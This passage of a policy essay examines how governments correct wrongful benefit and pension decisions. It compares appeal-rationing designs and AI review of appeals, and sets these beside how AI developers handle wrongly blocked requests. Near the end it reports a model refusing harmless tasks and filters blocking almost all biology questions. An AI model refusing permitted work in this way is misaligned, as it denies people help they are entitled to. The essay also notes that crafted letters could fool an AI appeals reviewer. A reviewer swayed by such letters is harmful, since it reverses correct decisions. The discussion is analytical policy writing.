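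The department already checked samples of its payments, but the error was too small a part of any one year's spending to show up. It learned of the problem from individual pensioners, and from the former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies, who sent it examples from January 2020. A scan of the whole system that August confirmed the error. If the department had stopped listening to individuals, it might have kept underpaying pensioners for years.

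The Department for Work and Pensions at first reviewed only the cases of people who contacted it, and paid about 2,000 of them a total of £14 million. In January 2021 it began working through its own records. By the end of March 2025 it had found 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million, according to its *State Pension underpayments* (2025). Some cases appear in more than one row of the table.

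| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Share of cases | Average arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 | 15% | £5,553 |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 | 11% | £11,725 |
| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 | 37% | £2,203 |

The work was slow and prone to error. The department had planned about 400,000 reviews by the end of 2023, with 544 staff, many of them experienced people it had to move from other pension work. The National Audit Office found that the complicated rules and manual processes behind the original errors also caused new ones during the correction. Records were another problem, because the department normally deletes them four years after a pensioner or their spouse dies. In some cases it knew it owed money to a dead pensioner but could not find an estate to pay.

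The department also decided which cases counted as errors. Before 2008, some people could get a higher pension when their spouse retired, but only if they made a new claim, and many may not have known this. The department concluded that it had made no error in those cases, so it did not review them. Anyone in this group who claims now gets only 12 months of back payments.

A second pension correction went much worse because people had to apply. Some parents and carers had missed out on Home Responsibilities Protection, which reduced the years of contributions they needed for a full pension. According to Which?'s *State pension error impacting mothers*, the government could not identify them or correct their records automatically, so the tax authority wrote to people who might be affected and invited them to apply. It sent 370,018 letters. According to the Department for Work and Pensions'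 *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments* (2025), the exercise had found 12,379 underpayments and paid £104 million by March 2025.

The department had set aside £1.2 billion for these arrears and cut the sum to £29.8 million within a year. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2024-25* attributes the change mainly to a lower estimate of how many people would apply. The amount the government owed them had not necessarily changed. LCP, a pensions consultancy, thought the online forms put people off, and that some mistook the letters for a scam or did not understand the issue.

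A third correction, which began on 13 April 2026, combines the two methods. From 2015 to 2025, officials followed faulty guidance on averaging the earnings of Carer's Allowance recipients, and so charged some of them with debts they did not owe. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), says that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) will review more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. Most of them need to do nothing, but those with older cases, for which the department may no longer hold records, will have to fill in an online form. Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, citing the Guardian, reports that the department is still collecting debts from people whose cases it has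 yet to review and is not reopening debts caused by its other failings.

These cases give the benefits agency a strong reason to log every data match. With a log, it can list the 4,000 refused claimants whose files contain a stranger's wages and decide each claim again.

Reopening can also start from a single appeal. The National Audit Office recommended that the department routinely check each underpayment it detects for a cause that could affect other people. At the benefits agency, once the first claimant proved that the wages were a stranger's, the agency would search for other claimants with the same error. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* argues that when one person's request also solves the problem for others, they have less reason to file their own. These measures don't help most people whose errors are specific to their own cases.

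### One verified appeal per decision

Limiting attempts requires knowing who is filing. Claimants would prove their identity, specify the decision they dispute and appeal it once. In the extreme case where everyone would otherwise try seven times, this cuts reviews from about half a million to 100,000 and errors from about 49,600 to 10,500.

Schmitz and colleagues count more than 100 jurisdictions with some digital identity system, though the quality varies widely. They note that these systems can also pre-fill forms with information the government already has, which makes it easier for people to apply for what they are owed. A pre-filled appeal could show the wages on file and let the claimant confirm or dispute them.

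Even with the limit, if every refused person uses their one appeal, the agency receives 20 times as many appeals as when only the wrongly refused appealed. The limit also doesn't prevent very long appeals or forged letters. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, warns that extra identity checks conflict with the aim of accessible services, and that the law may restrict them.

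Allowing only one appeal is also hard on honest people who make mistakes, like a carer who sends the wrong document. The agency could allow a second appeal when the claimant offers a new fact that a reviewer can check with someone else, such as a doctor or a landlord, but not when the claimant only rewords the argument.

### Full appeals for the gravest decisions

The agency could reserve a full hearing for decisions that would do severe or irreversible harm, such as the loss of a home, and give everyone else a brief check or a written explanation. The workshop report *Challenging the Machine*, by Susan Landau and colleagues, supports the general idea by advising governments to work out how much contestability each area needs and design for it. Medicare did something similar when it prioritized patients' appeals over hospitals' during its backlog. According to mySociety, Britain's information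 regulator ranks complaints about refused requests for government documents by public benefit.

Both of those criteria are fairly easy to apply. Medicare could see whether an appeal came from a patient or a hospital, and a regulator can judge the public interest in a document from the request. It is much harder to tell from outside how badly a refusal will hurt a claimant. If eviction notices get people hearings, adversaries will forge them, and other claimants will learn from chatbots which hardships to mention.

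The agency can reduce this problem by using facts in its own records, such as whether the benefit was the person's only income. But that would wrongly exclude some people, because a refusal that looks minor on file may stop a carer from paying the rent, and the agency won't know unless it asks.

The gravity of a case also doesn't indicate whether the refusal was wrong. A tier of the 5,000 gravest cases may contain no larger share of errors than any other 5,000 refusals, so this design directs reviews to the cases where an error would do the most harm, which are not necessarily those where errors are most likely.

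### Drawing appeals at random

When an agency cannot review every appeal properly, it could choose some at random and review those in full. The British Academy awards research grants by lottery among applications that score above a cutoff, which saves both the academy and applicants the work of separating near-equal candidates (mySociety). Refused claimants have a stronger complaint about losing a draw than grant applicants do, because the law entitles some of them to the money.

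A lottery helps against a capable adversary because better writing does not improve the odds of being drawn, and neither does filing more often if the agency verifies identities. It also makes small filing burdens better at deterring weak appeals. Suppose an appeal takes $10 worth of effort, and an undeserving appeal is worth $100 if someone reviews it. An undeserving appeal is then worth filing only while the chance of review is above 10%. With 5,000 reviews available, people with weak cases would stop joining once about 50,000 people had appealed.

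But most wrongly refused people would get no review. If all 100,000 appeal and the agency draws 5,000, each has a one in 20 chance, however strong the case or urgent the need. The agency could give more tickets to people facing eviction, though it would then have to check who qualified.

### What 5,000 reviews can achieve

Suppose the agency can conduct 5,000 full reviews and all 100,000 refused people appeal. A lottery would select about 250 people who were wrongly refused and 4,750 who were correctly refused. At the success rates used earlier, reviewers would reverse 200 of the wrongful refusals and 475 of the correct ones.

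Alternatively, the agency could use 1,825 reviews for a random audit, leaving 3,175 for grave cases. Auditors would find about 91 wrongful refusals, about 55 of them caused by the faulty data match. If they recognised the match as the cause, reopening the cases it affected could help up to 3,000 people.

| Use of the reviews | Wrongful refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
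| Lottery for 5,000 appeals | 200 | 475 |
| Audit of 1,825, cause missed | 91 | 0 |
| Audit of 1,825, match found and cases reopened | up to 3,036 | 0 |
| 3,175 grave cases, after the repair | 52 | 311 |

The audit does better in this comparison partly because the auditors are assumed to get evidence from employers and make no mistakes, while the lottery reviewers rely on what appellants send them. If the lottery reviewers were as accurate as the auditors, they would correct all 250 wrongful refusals they drew and reverse no correct ones. The audit's advantage also depends on there being a shared fault and on the agency having logged whom it affected. If every error were specific to one case, there would be no group of affected cases to reopen.

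The most doubtful assumption is that reopening uses none of the 5,000 reviews. If caseworkers had to decide all 4,000 affected claims by hand, the remaining 3,175 reviews would cover only about 2,400 of the 3,000 wrongly refused people and leave none for grave cases. The agency would then need more money or a way to settle the easy cases automatically, such as by rerunning the match with dates of birth.

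The last row assumes that about 2% of refusals in grave cases are wrong, the same rate as among all refusals left after the repair. Reviewers would then make six wrong reversals for each correct one. That ratio would be acceptable to someone who thinks refusing an entitled person facing eviction is at least six times worse than paying someone who isn't entitled. Anyone else should want more accurate reviews first, which an agency with fewer cases to hear can perhaps afford.

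A lottery need not do so much worse than an audit. If everybody appeals, a random draw of appeals is a random sample of refusals, and a draw of 5,000 would include about 150 victims of the data match. The lottery does badly in the table because its reviewers treat each file as a separate dispute. Abiri argues for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. A lottery could meet that standard if reviewers recorded the cause of each error and could have every similar case reopened.

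The draw could also replace appeal rates as a warning sign of flaws in the system. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how many decisions people challenge, because a high rate may point to such a flaw. That rate is no longer informative when an AI assistant appeals every refusal, but the error rate in a random draw still is.

### Could AI review every appeal?

All these designs ration reviews. If AI could review 100,000 appeals accurately and cheaply, rationing would be much less necessary, and the argument for moving away from individual appeals would be far weaker.

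Schmitz and colleagues report that some countries already use AI to screen and sort cases, draft letters and decide routine cases without a person. They cite a 2025 benchmark as a sign that AI agents are getting better at tasks similar to government work, but add that agents remain difficult to evaluate on government tasks and that the law often prevents automated decisions. Governments have mostly used AI for single steps, so this is better evidence that AI can add capacity than that it can tell a good appeal from a bad one.

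If everyone appeals once, an AI reviewer has to keep its false reversal rate below 4.2%, the same limit as for a human reviewer, or below about 1.7% after the repair. An agency could test this on refusals it has already confirmed as correct. If the AI reversed none of 70 such refusals, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate was below 4.2%. The 1.7% limit would require about 175 refusals with no reversals. If the AI wrongly reversed a few, the test would have to be larger.

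Those tests have to include appeals by people trying to fool the system, because the false reversal rate depends on who is appealing. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, but an AI reviewer has the same weaknesses across thousands of appeals, and someone who finds a kind of letter that works can share it. The false reversal rate could rise from 1% in March to 20% in April. The agency would need people to check a random sample of the AI's reversals every week, using evidence from outside the file.

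Consistency is a separate requirement. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce a challenged decision from the same inputs, which requires records of each version in use. For appeals, the agency could also submit each test case twice with the same facts, once written fluently and once clumsily. If only the fluent version wins, the AI is rewarding style. But a consistent reviewer can still be wrong, and would then refuse every carer whose arrangement it misunderstood.

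A safer arrangement uses AI to decide which appeals a person should see. If the AI were only as accurate as the human reviewers in the earlier example, it would pass on appeals against 4,000 wrongful refusals and 9,500 correct ones. If human reviewers then judged those 13,500 appeals independently at the same success rates, they would reverse 3,200 wrongful refusals and 950 correct ones.

| Reviewing 100,000 appeals | Cost | Errors among the 100,000 refusals |
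|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 5,000 |
| One human review each | $20 million | 10,500 |
| AI at $10 each, then human review of 13,500 | $3.7 million | 2,750 |

Two mediocre reviews in a row do better than one here because a deceptive appeal has to get past both, but only if the reviews fail for different reasons. A forged letter from an employer that convinces the AI may well convince the human reviewer too, unless the reviewer calls the employer. An official who just accepts the AI's recommendation adds nothing. The agency would also need almost three times the 5,000 human reviews in the previous example. Compared with human review of every appeal, it would turn away 800 more wrongly refused people, most of them without an official hearing their case.

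TNO adds that governments using AI this way risk bias, decisions they can't explain and dependence on one supplier. The supplier's interests matter particularly in appeals, because a company that sold the agency both the original system and the one reviewing its decisions would be checking its own work, possibly with a model that misses the same errors.

### How AI developers handle wrongly blocked requests

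AI developers already run a decision system in which capable adversaries are the main concern. Their misuse filters screen an enormous number of requests and block those that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The developers correct wrongful refusals mostly by adjusting the filters, and they offer individuals a separate route to access based on who they are.

When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it does not show how often the filters were wrong. An average can also hide a heavy burden on one group. If security researchers accounted for 1% of sessions and the filters interrupted all of them, those interruptions would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. SC Media's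 *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who said the model refused even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

Anthropic chose to accept many mistaken blocks in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users usually still got some answer.

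The benefits agency's threshold formula shows why such a filter blocks so many requests. If a developer considers helping someone make a biological weapon 9,999 times worse than turning away a student, it should answer only when it is more than 99.99% sure that the request is harmless. Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin, blocking requests that are very likely harmless.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the filter learns from, asked experts for comments and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%, though this figure again covers all blocks, not just mistaken ones. This systemic correction helped students and patients who had never complained, but it came too late for the questions they had already asked. The company still intends to block professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

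People can contest a block only if they know about it. Fable 5 at first had some safeguards that users could not see. Anthropic chose hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. Within days, it called this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and promised to show users every block and give software developers a reason for each one.

For individuals, the main route is vetted access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply to have the cybersecurity filters relaxed. The programme has three tiers, for defensive work, authorised attacks on test targets, and tests of critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can join only the first, and must provide official photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. Each organisation submits one application. Anthropic aims to answer first-tier applications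 within two days and second-tier applications within two weeks, but second-tier reviews are running late.

The company asks who the person is and what work they do, rather than reviewing the blocked request again as an appeal would, because a capable adversary would supply a persuasive explanation of any single request. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and generally does not accept a screenshot. The benefits agency could likewise decide appeals by giving little weight to the letter and a lot to the payroll record.

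Applicants rejected by Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* have few rights. They can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. An earlier October 2026 version of the program lists general reasons for refusal, including the type of work an organisation does, its legal environment and its customers. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The terms describe no independent review.

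OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Approved users can contact support if the filter unexpectedly blocks clearly defensive work, which is closer to an appeal of a single request. But if a person fails verification, support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key for individual access, so someone with a good case but little money may never get a decision.

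OpenAI has already faced a shared-cause error in the verification itself. After correcting a technical fault, it removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and emailed their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. If the fault had let people through without proper checks, OpenAI had good reason to suspend them. But it knew which accounts were affected and still left their owners to reapply.
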